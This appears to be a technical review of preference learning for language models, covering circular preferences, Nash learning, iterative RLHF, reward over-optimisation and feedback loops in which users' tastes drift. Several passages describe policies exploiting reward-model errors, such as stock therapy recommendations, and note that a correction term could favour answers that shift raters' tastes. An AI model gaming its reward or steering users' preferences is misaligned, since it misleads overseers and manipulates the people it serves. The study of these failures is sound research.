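The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is to train each new policy to beat the current one. If the current policy is concise, the next release will be thorough, the second warm, and the third concise again. The company ends up where it started, much as in the number games, even though two-thirds of raters prefer each release to the one before. Retraining a Bradley–Terry reward model on comparisons with each new release would produce the same sequence. The average over the three releases is a third of each style, which is the equilibrium.

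Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply Nash learning to image generators. They note that always training the best response to the current policy can be unstable, so they keep each new policy close to the previous one. A common rule of this kind is:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta A_t(y)}$$

The advantage $A_t(y)$ is the win rate of answer $y$ against the current policy, minus one half, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 6$ and a policy that starts out half concise, the shares develop as follows:

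| Step | Concise | Warm | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 9 | 14% | 76% | 10% |
| 14 | 87% | 7% | 7% |

The policy still cycles, and the swings get larger. Smaller steps slow this growth but do not stop it, because the product of the three shares, which is largest for an even mix, shrinks at every step. The average of the first 14 policies is already close to a third each, at 33 per cent concise, 38 per cent warm and 29 per cent thorough. With small enough steps, the long-run average stays near the equilibrium even though no single policy does.

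An average of policies is awkward to deploy because a company would have to store many versions of a large model and pick one at random for each answer. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, avoid this by playing the game after training. They draw candidate answers from an existing model, use a preference model to compare each pair, and run self-play over those candidates only. Averaging is then simple arithmetic on a short list of probabilities.

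### Making the final policy settle

Regularisation is one way to make the final policy settle. Both players pay a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for straying from a reference policy. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, explain that the game then has a single equilibrium:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta}$$

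They also show that an "extragradient" update converges to the equilibrium of such games. The update takes a trial step, then uses the payoffs there to compute the real step from the original position.

But the penalty also moves the equilibrium. Suppose the reference policy is 80 per cent concise, 10 per cent warm and 10 per cent thorough, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The policy then settles at about 63 per cent concise, 7 per cent warm and 30 per cent thorough. A policy that always wrote thorough answers would beat it 59 per cent of the time. A smaller penalty reduces this bias but does less to stop the circling.

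Optimistic updates avoid the bias by replacing the current advantage $A_t$ with $2A_t - A_{t-1}$, the value it will have next if the latest change repeats. If the advantage of thorough answers has fallen from 3 points to 2, the policy updates as if it were 1, so it starts to turn before it overshoots. With small enough steps, it spirals inwards.

In December 2025, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved that the final policy converges under this rule. After an initial period, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof has three conditions:

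- The preference probabilities stay fixed during training.
- Some equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability. An earlier proof, by Wei and colleagues in 2020, required the equilibrium to be unique, which Chen and colleagues do not need.
- The step size multiplied by the largest margin over an even split is below one half. In the example, the largest margin is one-sixth, so $\eta$ must be below 3, half the value used in the table.

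The second condition is a serious restriction. If a fourth, incoherent answer loses to the other three, no equilibrium will use it, so the proof no longer applies. Language models can write a vast number of bad answers to any question. The method may still work in such cases, but the theorem does not cover them.

The initial period may also be long. The bound on its length grows with the sixth power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest share that any answer has in the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues think the true figure is lower. In their tests on artificial games with 10 and 100 answers, the method did better than regularised methods. They did not have the resources to reproduce the result on a language model.

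Finding the exact equilibrium also has limited value if the preference probabilities are wrong. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* that the preference margins a policy depends on can be too small to distinguish from noise, so a small error may reverse which answer wins. They instead train against the worst case in a range of plausible probabilities.

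### Separating the ranking from the circle

Real preferences could be partly a ranking and partly circular. A method known as the combinatorial Hodge decomposition separates the two, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds a statistical model on it. It starts from the log odds $s_{ij}$ that people prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$, which are 0 for an even split and 0.69 for two to one:

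$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

The ranking part is a difference in scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the cyclic part $c_{ij}$ is what remains. If every pair counts equally, an answer's score is its average log odds against all the answers, counting its log odds against itself as 0. In the three-group example, all the scores are 0, so the log odds are entirely cyclic.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test for the cyclic part. Bradley–Terry scores fit a set of preferences perfectly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop. Preferences can fail this test without being circular. In an example of Xing's, A is the best answer, B comes second and C last, and most people get every comparison right. With numbers that Xing's analysis allows, A beats both B and C with about 60 per cent of the vote, and B beats C with 88 per cent:

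| Comparison | Log odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.4 | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| C over A | −0.4 | −1.07 | 0.67 |

The loop adds up to 2.0 instead of zero, although the majorities all agree with one ranking. The Bradley–Terry fit also ranks B above A. With 100 votes per pair, B gets about 128 votes and A gets 120, because B beats C by such a wide margin.

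Xing's explanation is limited attention. Raters may easily see what is wrong with C when they compare it with B, but miss it when they compare it with A. A near-even vote can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that an important difference is hard to notice. Collecting more votes of the same kind won't show which is true.

In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) note that a cyclic part makes circular preferences likely but not certain. The preferences become circular only when the cyclic part outweighs the ranking part.

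### What better reward models show

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the R-Zero team) builds this split into a reward model, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which gives every answer a score and a vector. In the smallest version, the vector works like a compass direction, and an answer gains an advantage over any answer less than half a turn behind it. Three answers that point 120 degrees apart therefore beat each other in a circle.

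Huang and colleagues first trained the hybrid model on data they had arranged so that three answers beat one another in a circle and a fourth beat all three. The hybrid model learned both patterns. A model with only the two-number vector failed, because no direction can be less than half a turn ahead of all three answers in such a circle. The hybrid can give the fourth answer a higher score.

They then trained on ordinary preference data and tested on RewardBench 2, where a model mostly has to pick the best of four answers. The table shows the best version of each kind of model:

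| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Vectors only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The hybrid beat the better of the two alternatives by 1.23 percentage points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. It is therefore a somewhat better reward model, but the gain is weak evidence that human preferences are circular. When a question has one best answer, a model could score perfectly by ranking the answers, without representing any circular preferences. Such preferences are most likely among answers of similar quality, the wide middle of Czarnecki's spinning top, but the benchmark mostly compares good answers with bad ones.

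Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may also capture some of the ranking. If it were purely cyclic, its vectors should average to zero, but in the Gemma model they averaged (0.13, −0.51).

The gains are also about as large as the effect of unrelated design choices. Removing the limit on vector length raised a larger Llama version's score from 70.67 to 71.25, above the best result in the table. A more direct test would check whether the hybrid predicts circles in human votes it was not trained on.

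### How often preferences are circular

The most direct measure is the share of circular triples, meaning sets of three answers where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This share can depend on whether one judge made all three choices or each choice is a majority vote. In the three-group example, the majority votes form a circular triple even though no individual's choices do.

Noise also produces circles. If a judge tossed a coin for every comparison, a quarter of triples would be circular. If a judge has a firm ranking but gets each comparison wrong with independent probability $q$, the expected share is $q(1-q)$. A circle appears when the judge reverses only the comparison between the best and worst answers, or only the other two comparisons.

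Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, measured circular triples among language models that judged long answers. The last column shows the error rate that would be enough to explain each result without any circular preference:

| Judge | Circular triples | Sufficient error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 5% |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | 19% |

These errors need not be random. Swapping the order of the two answers lowered the accuracy of Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 by about two percentage points but hardly affected GPT-4o, so sensitivity to order may explain part of the difference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests another explanation, that one model may switch between several consistent rankings, which would make it resemble the three groups of raters.

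Jahan and colleagues also assembled 1.3 million human preferences, but they don't report how often these form circular triples. That rate would be hard to interpret without an estimate of human error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on cleaning up preference data, reports an agreement rate for plain human annotation of 81 per cent in objective cases and 76 per cent in subjective ones. If all the disagreements were independent errors around a single ranking, about 15 per cent of triples in objective cases and 18 per cent in subjective ones would be circular by chance.

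*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats circles mainly as a problem to fix. When annotations form a circle that contradicts a reward model trained on checked data, it corrects them or gives them less weight. This is sensible if the circles are mistakes, but if they come from groups with different tastes, it removes real disagreement, and anyone who later looks for circles in the cleaned data will find fewer.

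Pásztor and colleagues found a much higher figure, with circles for 57 per cent of questions. Their voters were five reward models, trained to judge helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each question had 20 answers, and it counted if even one of the 1,140 possible triples of answers formed a circle. The result shows that combining several criteria by majority vote often produces at least one circle, but it does not measure how often people's votes do.

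The best evidence about human preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Xing found that its votes have a cyclic part larger than sampling noise can explain. A Bradley–Terry model therefore misses a real pattern in the votes, but the majorities could still all agree with one ranking, as in the example with A, B and C.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) describes a departure of this kind in 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predicted. A factor of 1.37 in log odds would turn a predicted 60–40 split into about 64–36. The proposed reason is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters compare them on those details alone. Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard order.

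Arena results also combine many questions, so circles on individual questions could cancel out. Detecting those circles would take many votes on the same answers. Even in the three-group example, asking one random rater about each pair would produce a circle only a third of the time, not much more than the quarter expected from coin tosses. A two-thirds majority needs about 36 votes per pair to be two standard errors above an even split.

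Human votes therefore depart from the Bradley–Terry model more than chance would explain, but these studies do not show how often majorities are circular when people judge chatbot answers. Nash learning would help if such circles were common, but if they are rare, most of its benefit would have to come from something else, such as predicting ordinary preferences more accurately.

### Tiring of a common style

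Policies could also cycle because people get bored. Suppose all users agree and always prefer the style they have seen least recently. A company that trains each release on the latest votes would move from concise to thorough to warm and back to concise, if that is the order in which users last saw them. Every release would win its vote, as in the three-group example, but here the users' preferences change, which makes this an induced preference shift.

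At any moment, these users have a single consistent ranking, so a test for circular preferences would find none. But the company might create a circle by pooling votes from different months. If it compared concise with warm just after a warm release, warm with thorough just after a thorough one, and thorough with concise just after a concise one, the older style would win each time. The pooled votes would look like those of the three groups.

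The difference matters because the convergence proof assumes fixed preferences. If users get bored with a style, an equilibrium calculated from last year's votes may no longer be an equilibrium. Varying the styles could still help, since no style would become common enough to be tiresome, but the right mix would depend on how quickly people tire of a style and how soon they recover.

None of the measurements above tests for boredom, because they don't link a rater's choices to what that rater had been reading. An experiment could randomly assign some users to several weeks of mostly concise answers and others to mostly warm ones, then show everyone the same pairs. Boredom would make each group less likely to choose the style it had been reading. Familiarity could instead make people prefer the style they are used to, and the loop would then tend towards lock-in rather than cycling.

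## Retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs

A policy can go wrong even if people's preferences are consistent and fixed, because a reward model only estimates those preferences and is unreliable for answers unlike its training data. The policy drifts towards answers the reward model overrates, so the scores keep rising while people's opinion of the answers levels off or falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

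*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), from Anthropic, describes an early case in which policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. When raters tried to provoke harmful answers, they picked the more harmful of two, so the comparisons showed the reward model what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply to a sensitive question would look like. Stock replies such as recommending therapy scored near the top of the range for harmlessness.

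### Why developers expected retraining to help

Bai and colleagues had noticed that their reward models were least reliable for high-scoring answers, probably because few answers in the training data scored that high. They proposed a loop, now usually called iterative RLHF:

1. Train the best policy possible with the current reward model.
2. Ask people to compare answers from this policy.
3. Add these comparisons to the old ones, train a new reward model, use it to train a new policy, and repeat.

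If the policy has found a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, raters will now see such answers and reject them, and the next reward model should score them lower. The policy helps to remove flaws in the reward model by exposing them, much as Hillis's parasites did for sorting networks. But Hillis could check whether a list was in order, while a reward model can only be as good as the raters' choices.

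Bai and colleagues tested the idea by training two policies on equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from their early models, and the other used an even mixture of comparisons from early, improved and recent models. Raters clearly preferred the second policy, so the newer comparisons were more useful for the same amount of data. Meta's Llama 2 also improved with this method, according to *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process rather than a single step.

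### What repeated rounds achieve

Measuring over-optimisation requires an external standard, and asking people to judge every version of a policy is expensive. Most experiments therefore use a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Researchers train a smaller reward model on the gold model's choices, use the smaller model to train the policy, and can check the policy's gold score at any point.

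Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance. Most versions of the method gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in all of them.

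Two design choices made a large difference. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was more reliable than continuing from the previous policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from a policy that had already over-optimised, it usually failed to recover even with a better reward model, partly because its answers had become too uniform.

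A separate reason to restart from a fixed model appears in the mathematics of Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and one round of training moves a policy from an even split to 55 per cent A. If every round keeps the policy close to the original model, it stays at 55 per cent. If every round instead keeps it close to the latest policy, the small changes add up, and the policy writes A 88 per cent of the time after ten rounds and 98 per cent after twenty. The 40 per cent of raters who prefer B then almost never see it. This is lock-in, although the preferences never changed and the preference probabilities were exactly right. It does no harm if A is the correct answer to a sum, but it does if A and B are two kinds of joke. (With circular preferences, the same loop can oscillate instead.)

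Developers can also retrain more often. In a standard single round, all the comparisons are between answers from the starting model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a nine-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. They also used a method for choosing which answers to compare, and needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a single round with 200,000. A larger reward model again judged the answers in place of people.

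Earlier methods of this kind improve for a while and then get rapidly worse, or "tank", as Asghari and colleagues put it. They remedied this by adding a small positive number to the training signal for each answer. Without it, the signal is the answer's predicted chance of winning minus one half, so a 60–40 pair gives +0.10 for one answer and −0.10 for the other. Adding 0.02 would change these to +0.12 and −0.08. One possible reason this helps is that making an answer less likely shifts probability to other answers, including ones that nobody has compared, and the added number reduces that shift.

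The best evidence from a real product is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 generations of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed with new data and reward models. In week-long trials with randomly chosen users, seven of the eight generations released to the public increased engagement, and one raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4 per cent. Retraining can therefore go on for many rounds without a collapse. But over-optimisation still happened in the twelfth generation, when a reward model trained on user data gave the model a win rate above 70 per cent while real engagement fell. Meta noticed because it could compare the scores with the trial results. Engagement is only a partial check, however, since people may spend more time with a chatbot that is worse for them.

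### A leader that ignores its follower

The experiments so far suggest that retraining helps but leaves some exploitation. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) offers an explanation by treating the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader because its answers become the data to which the next reward model, the follower, adapts.

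Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the reward model's. For any policy, retraining produces a reward model $\phi^*(\theta)$, and the policy then earns a score $J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$. A small change in the policy affects this score in two ways:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{usual term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}$$

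The usual term is the change in score if the reward model stays the same. The steering term is the further change from retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers. Standard iterative RLHF uses only the usual term, so each round trains the policy as if the current reward model were permanent.

Suppose the reward model overrates answers with many headings. With only the usual term, adding headings raises the score, so the policy adds more. The steering term accounts for the later effect, since raters will mark these answers down and the next reward model will score them lower. With both terms, the policy gains less from adding headings.

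Without the steering term, the policy can exploit one error after another. By the time retraining has corrected the score for headings, the policy may have shifted to another kind of answer that the reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call this "alignment collapse" and argue that retraining can even reinforce the errors. When the labels are truthful, this seems most likely if the reward model is too simple to fit all the data, so that correcting one score distorts others.

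The steering term favours any answer that leads the next reward model to score the policy more highly. It discourages exploitation only because the labels are truthful, so showing raters an overrated answer lowers its future score and showing them an underrated one raises it. Gauthier and colleagues assume that the true preferences are fixed. If answers could also change what raters like, the same term would favour answers that make raters easier to please. A correction designed for the first loop, between policy and reward model, could therefore make an induced preference shift worse.

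### Restoring the missing term

Computing the steering term exactly is impractical for a large model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore approximate it with a correction to each answer's score, and call the method foresighted policy optimisation:

$$\text{corrected score} = r(y) - \gamma\,\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(y) \rVert^2$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, $U(y)$ is the answer's true value, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The last factor measures how much the answer's score would move if the reward model trained on it. If $\gamma$ times this factor is 0.5, an answer with a score of 8 and a true value of 5 gets a corrected score of 6.5. An answer accurately scored at 7 keeps that score and now ranks higher.

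Nobody knows the true value, which is why a reward model is used. A second version of the method therefore estimates the reward model's error from how scores changed in the last retraining. If an answer's score has just fallen, the reward model was probably overrating it and may still be.

The first test was a toy problem in which an "answer" is a list of 50 numbers. An answer's true value is highest when the first three numbers are 2 and the rest are 0. The reward model was linear, so for each number it could represent only "more is better" or "less is better", not a best amount. Under standard training, the policy pushed the other 47 numbers further and further from 0, and the true value dropped. With the correction, the policy settled close to the best answer.

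In a second toy problem, the reward model was a small neural network. Standard training first approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. But Gauthier and colleagues also largely avoided the collapse without their correction, either by widening the network's two hidden layers from 32 units to 256 or by keeping all past data instead of only the latest 50 examples. Keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help. Ignoring the steering term therefore causes a collapse only if the reward model also has too little capacity or is trained on too little past data, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling old comparisons helps.

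The third test used a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, which is small enough to train on a laptop. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the original model stood in for people. Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

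| Correction | Wins over standard training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With access to true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Without access | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

The first row overstates the practical benefit. To compute the correction, the program used judgements from the stand-in for people on all eight answers, while standard training used only the judgement on the chosen one. Some of the advantage may come from this extra information. The second row is a fairer comparison, but the evidence is weak. The probability of a result at least this good by chance is 2.9 per cent in a one-sided test, and would be 5.7 per cent in a two-sided one. Each version was also trained only once.

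This test also does not establish that language models suffer alignment collapse, since it compares the trained policies only with one another and not with the model they started from. The stand-in's "true preference" was for answers to which it assigned high probability, whereas the final test measured truthfulness. Only the last layer of the reward model could learn, which gave it little capacity, and collapse is most likely when capacity is low. The theory assumes that any set of data has a single best reward model. That assumption failed at every point Gauthier and colleagues checked in the second toy problem, although their approximation still pointed in nearly the right direction there.

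### When raters can no longer tell answers apart

Iterative RLHF depends on raters noticing what is wrong with the policy's latest answers, which gets harder as the answers improve. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained on all their data correctly predicted raters' choices in 74 per cent of comparisons between answers from early models, 70 per cent for improved models, and 67 per cent for the most recent ones. Either the raters' choices had become less consistent or the differences between answers had become harder for the reward model to learn, and either change would weaken the training signal.

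A modest fall in raters' accuracy can greatly increase the number of votes needed to identify the better of two answers. If 74 per cent of raters prefer the better answer, about 17 votes put the majority two standard errors above an even split. At 67 per cent, it takes about 35 votes, and at 55 per cent about 400. Under Asghari and colleagues' rule, the signal to the policy also shrinks, from 0.24 for a 74 per cent win to 0.05 for a 55 per cent win.

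In Watson and Pollack's number games, populations that lost their gradient drifted at random. Human raters may cause something worse than drift, because their errors are systematic. Suppose raters slightly favour longer answers, by 0.3 on the Bradley–Terry scale. A short answer that is better than a long one by 1.0 still wins 67 per cent of the time. One that is better by only 0.2 wins 48 per cent of the time, so training favours the longer, worse answer. The bias was there from the start, but it decides the outcome only once the differences in quality become small. Meta's developers guard against this by filtering out some comparisons in which the answers differ too much in length or number of emojis.

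Persuasive wording could have the same effect as length, and it is harder to filter out. Retraining would not help, because the error would be in the labels and every new reward model would learn it. The simulations described above cannot measure this danger, since their judges are fixed models whose preferences count as correct by definition.

Choosing comparisons carefully can at least avoid wasting raters' time. Asghari and colleagues gave their reward model 100 slightly different final layers, each making its own prediction. For every prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the program selected the pair on which the predictions differed most. When the task was to classify a sentence's sentiment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

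Choosing pairs on which the reward model's predictions disagree is better than choosing pairs with a predicted even split, which is how R-Zero chooses maths problems. Suppose there are 100 predictions of the chance that a rater will prefer the first answer in a pair. If all of them are 50 per cent, the reward model has already learned that people are divided, and another vote would add little. If half are 90 per cent and half are 10 per cent, the average is the same, but a vote would help to settle which half is right. The method can therefore skip questions that merely divide people, but it still cannot get information from raters who cannot tell which answer is better.

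### Raters who change their answers

So far, we have assumed that each rater has a fixed opinion, even if it is sometimes hard to detect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people give the same moral judgement twice. Participants saw pairs of imaginary patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years of life they would gain, number of dependants and past drinking.

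Each session had 60 pairs. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent on pairs that involved more trade-offs.

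A changed answer may reflect a new opinion or a moment's inattention. To separate the two, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models. Noise in the choices would make the models differ, but it would not by itself make them differ more as the sessions get further apart. The models did differ slightly more when the sessions were further apart (the correlation between agreement and time was −0.12), which suggests that some people's priorities shifted.

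The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures. The 55 people with changeable answers but steady models look like noisy raters with a stable view. Another 153 people were unstable on both measures, and the weight they gave each feature changed a lot between sessions. Among the 196 with steady answers, many came to rely on fewer features over time. This could mean they had worked out what mattered to them, or were tired and taking shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers would also have to ask people for their reasons.

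Comparing repeated pairs within and between sessions could provide a more direct test. Answers that change within a session are mostly noise, so only the additional changes between sessions might reflect a real change of mind. For example, if people changed 10 per cent of their answers within a session and 14 per cent between sessions, about 4 points would need an explanation other than the noise seen within a session. The figure of 6 to 20 per cent combines repeats within and between sessions.

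Instability also made people harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. Part of this extra error is unavoidable, since no model can be right more than 80 per cent of the time about someone who gives their usual answer only 80 per cent of the time. But in three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as the training data aged.

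No AI system was being used to influence these participants or learning from their answers between sessions, so the changes were not part of a feedback loop. They show how much judgements can vary over two weeks without one. A company that found a similar amount of change among its users could not assume that its chatbot had caused it.

### Which old comparisons to keep

If opinions change, old comparisons become misleading, so a natural response is to give them less weight. Son and colleagues, cited by Keswani and colleagues, give the latest choices more weight when training a policy. This makes sense if people have really changed their minds, but it discards useful data if the variation in their choices is noise. Suppose a company collects the same number of comparisons every month for two years and halves their weight with each month of age. Its estimates will be about as noisy as if it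 had only three months of data.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, weight comparisons by relevance instead of age. Their concern is that a reward model with limited capacity should be accurate about the answers the policy writes now, not those it wrote at the start. Each comparison gets a weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l)}$$

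where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing answers, and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ give the chance that the current or the original policy writes them. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the winner and half as likely to write the loser, the weight is 1.5. If it is a tenth as likely to write either, the weight is 0.01, and the comparison hardly counts.

The method needs no new labels, and it outperformed standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But it can only reweight existing comparisons. If the policy writes answers unlike any in the data, a few comparisons get very large weights and the estimates become unreliable. Ackermann and colleagues discuss ways to even out the weights. They also assume that raters would still make the same choices today.

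Pooling all the data worked best for Wolf and colleagues, and keeping all past data prevented collapse in one of Gauthier and colleagues' toy problems. In both cases, though, the true preferences were fixed, so old labels never went out of date. When real people's choices change, the right weight for old comparisons depends on why they changed. If people have learned something, their newer choices are better evidence of what they want. If the model has shifted their tastes, discounting old comparisons makes the next reward model reflect that shift sooner and gives less weight to the only record of what people preferred before.

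## Generators retrained on what users choose, while users' tastes follow the generator

A generator can learn people's preferences without a reward model. Midjourney, an image generator, shows four pictures for each request, and users pick the one they want at higher resolution. The JourneyDB dataset collects these picks, so a new generator trained on it also learns from users' choices. This is self-consuming training, in which a generator learns from the outputs of earlier generators.

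Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop leads if tastes stay fixed. In each round, the generator produces $K$ candidates, a user picks one, and the next generator trains on the picks. The chance that the user picks candidate $x$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is how much users like it. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With very many, the share of output $x$ changes as follows:

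$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ over the current outputs}}$$

Small preferences compound under this rule, as they did when each round of RLHF kept the policy close to the latest one. If users like A more than B by 0.1, the ratio of A to B grows by about 10.5 per cent per round, and after 50 rounds it is 148 times its starting value. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the outputs converge on whatever users like most among the things the first generator could produce, and that everything else disappears. When users choose among many candidates, $t$ rounds give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of weight $1/t$ for moving away from the first generator. Each round of retraining therefore weakens the penalty as a side effect.

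They illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. A formula that favoured airplanes stood in for the users, and after ten rounds the generator produced almost only airplanes. In a second test, the formula favoured any picture that an image classifier could identify with confidence. The mix of classes became increasingly uneven because some classes are easier to identify than others, even though the formula didn't favour any class directly.

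### How this differs from model collapse

Self-consuming training is better known for model collapse, in which generators get worse as they learn from one another's outputs. This can happen even when no one selects among the outputs. If one output in 1,000 shows a rare bird, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and a generator trained on a sample without the bird may never draw it again. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes collapse to errors that accumulate over generations from too few samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk of the model's parameters, which gradually lose information about the real data.

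Ferbach and colleagues' main proofs assume unlimited samples and perfect learning, so none of these errors occur, yet variety still disappears. Collapse differs from this process as random drift differs from selection in the number games, where larger samples slow drift but not selection. Collapse also produces pictures that hardly anyone would want, while selection produces pictures that users like, with less and less variety.

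Real data from outside the loop helps with both problems, though researchers disagree about how much is enough. One approach keeps the original data and adds each generation's outputs to it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which errors leveled off under this approach, but it also cites an argument that the approach only delays the collapse.

### When tastes follow the output

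People who see thousands of generated pictures may come to like that kind of picture. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this possibility to the retraining loop. It describes each output $x$ by a list of features $\varphi(x)$, such as how much it looks like an airplane or a cat, and users' tastes by a list $w$ of how much they value each feature. Users like an output to the extent that its features match their tastes.

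The first rule updates the generator. Part of its new training data comes from users' picks, and the rest is reference data, which stays the same every round. With many candidates, the rule is:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,\frac{p_t(x)\,e^{\tau\, w_t\cdot\varphi(x)}}{Z_t}$$

Here $\eta$ is the synthetic share of the data, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the mix of outputs in the reference data, and $Z_t$ makes the shares of the picks add up to 1. The sharpness $\tau$ measures how reliably users pick what they like best, and when $\tau = 0$ they pick at random.

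The second rule updates the users, whose tastes move part of the way towards the average features of the new outputs, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

The drift rate $\beta$ sets how far they move. At 0.5, next round's tastes are halfway between the current tastes and the average output.

Without reference data, every single item is an equilibrium. If the generator produces only cats and users value only cats, users keep choosing cats and have no reason to change. The same is true of airplanes, so which one the system ends up with depends on how it started. (An even split between several equally liked items can also be an equilibrium, but a small imbalance will grow.)

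Two items are enough to show what drifting tastes add. Suppose A and B have no features in common, the sharpness is 5 and there is no reference data. A makes up only 10 per cent of the outputs, but users like it slightly more, at 0.55 against 0.45. The table follows the two rules with fixed tastes and with a drift rate of 0.5:

| Round | A's share, fixed tastes | A's share, drifting tastes | Liking for A, drifting tastes |
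|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 23% | 4% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.2% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 58% | under 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 94% | under 0.01% | under 0.01 |

With fixed tastes, the item users prefer wins, however rare it is at first. With drifting tastes, A gains ground for one round, but by then users have seen so much of B that they prefer it, and A never recovers. A also loses under much slower drift. In this example, it still wins at a drift rate of 0.02 but loses at 0.03.

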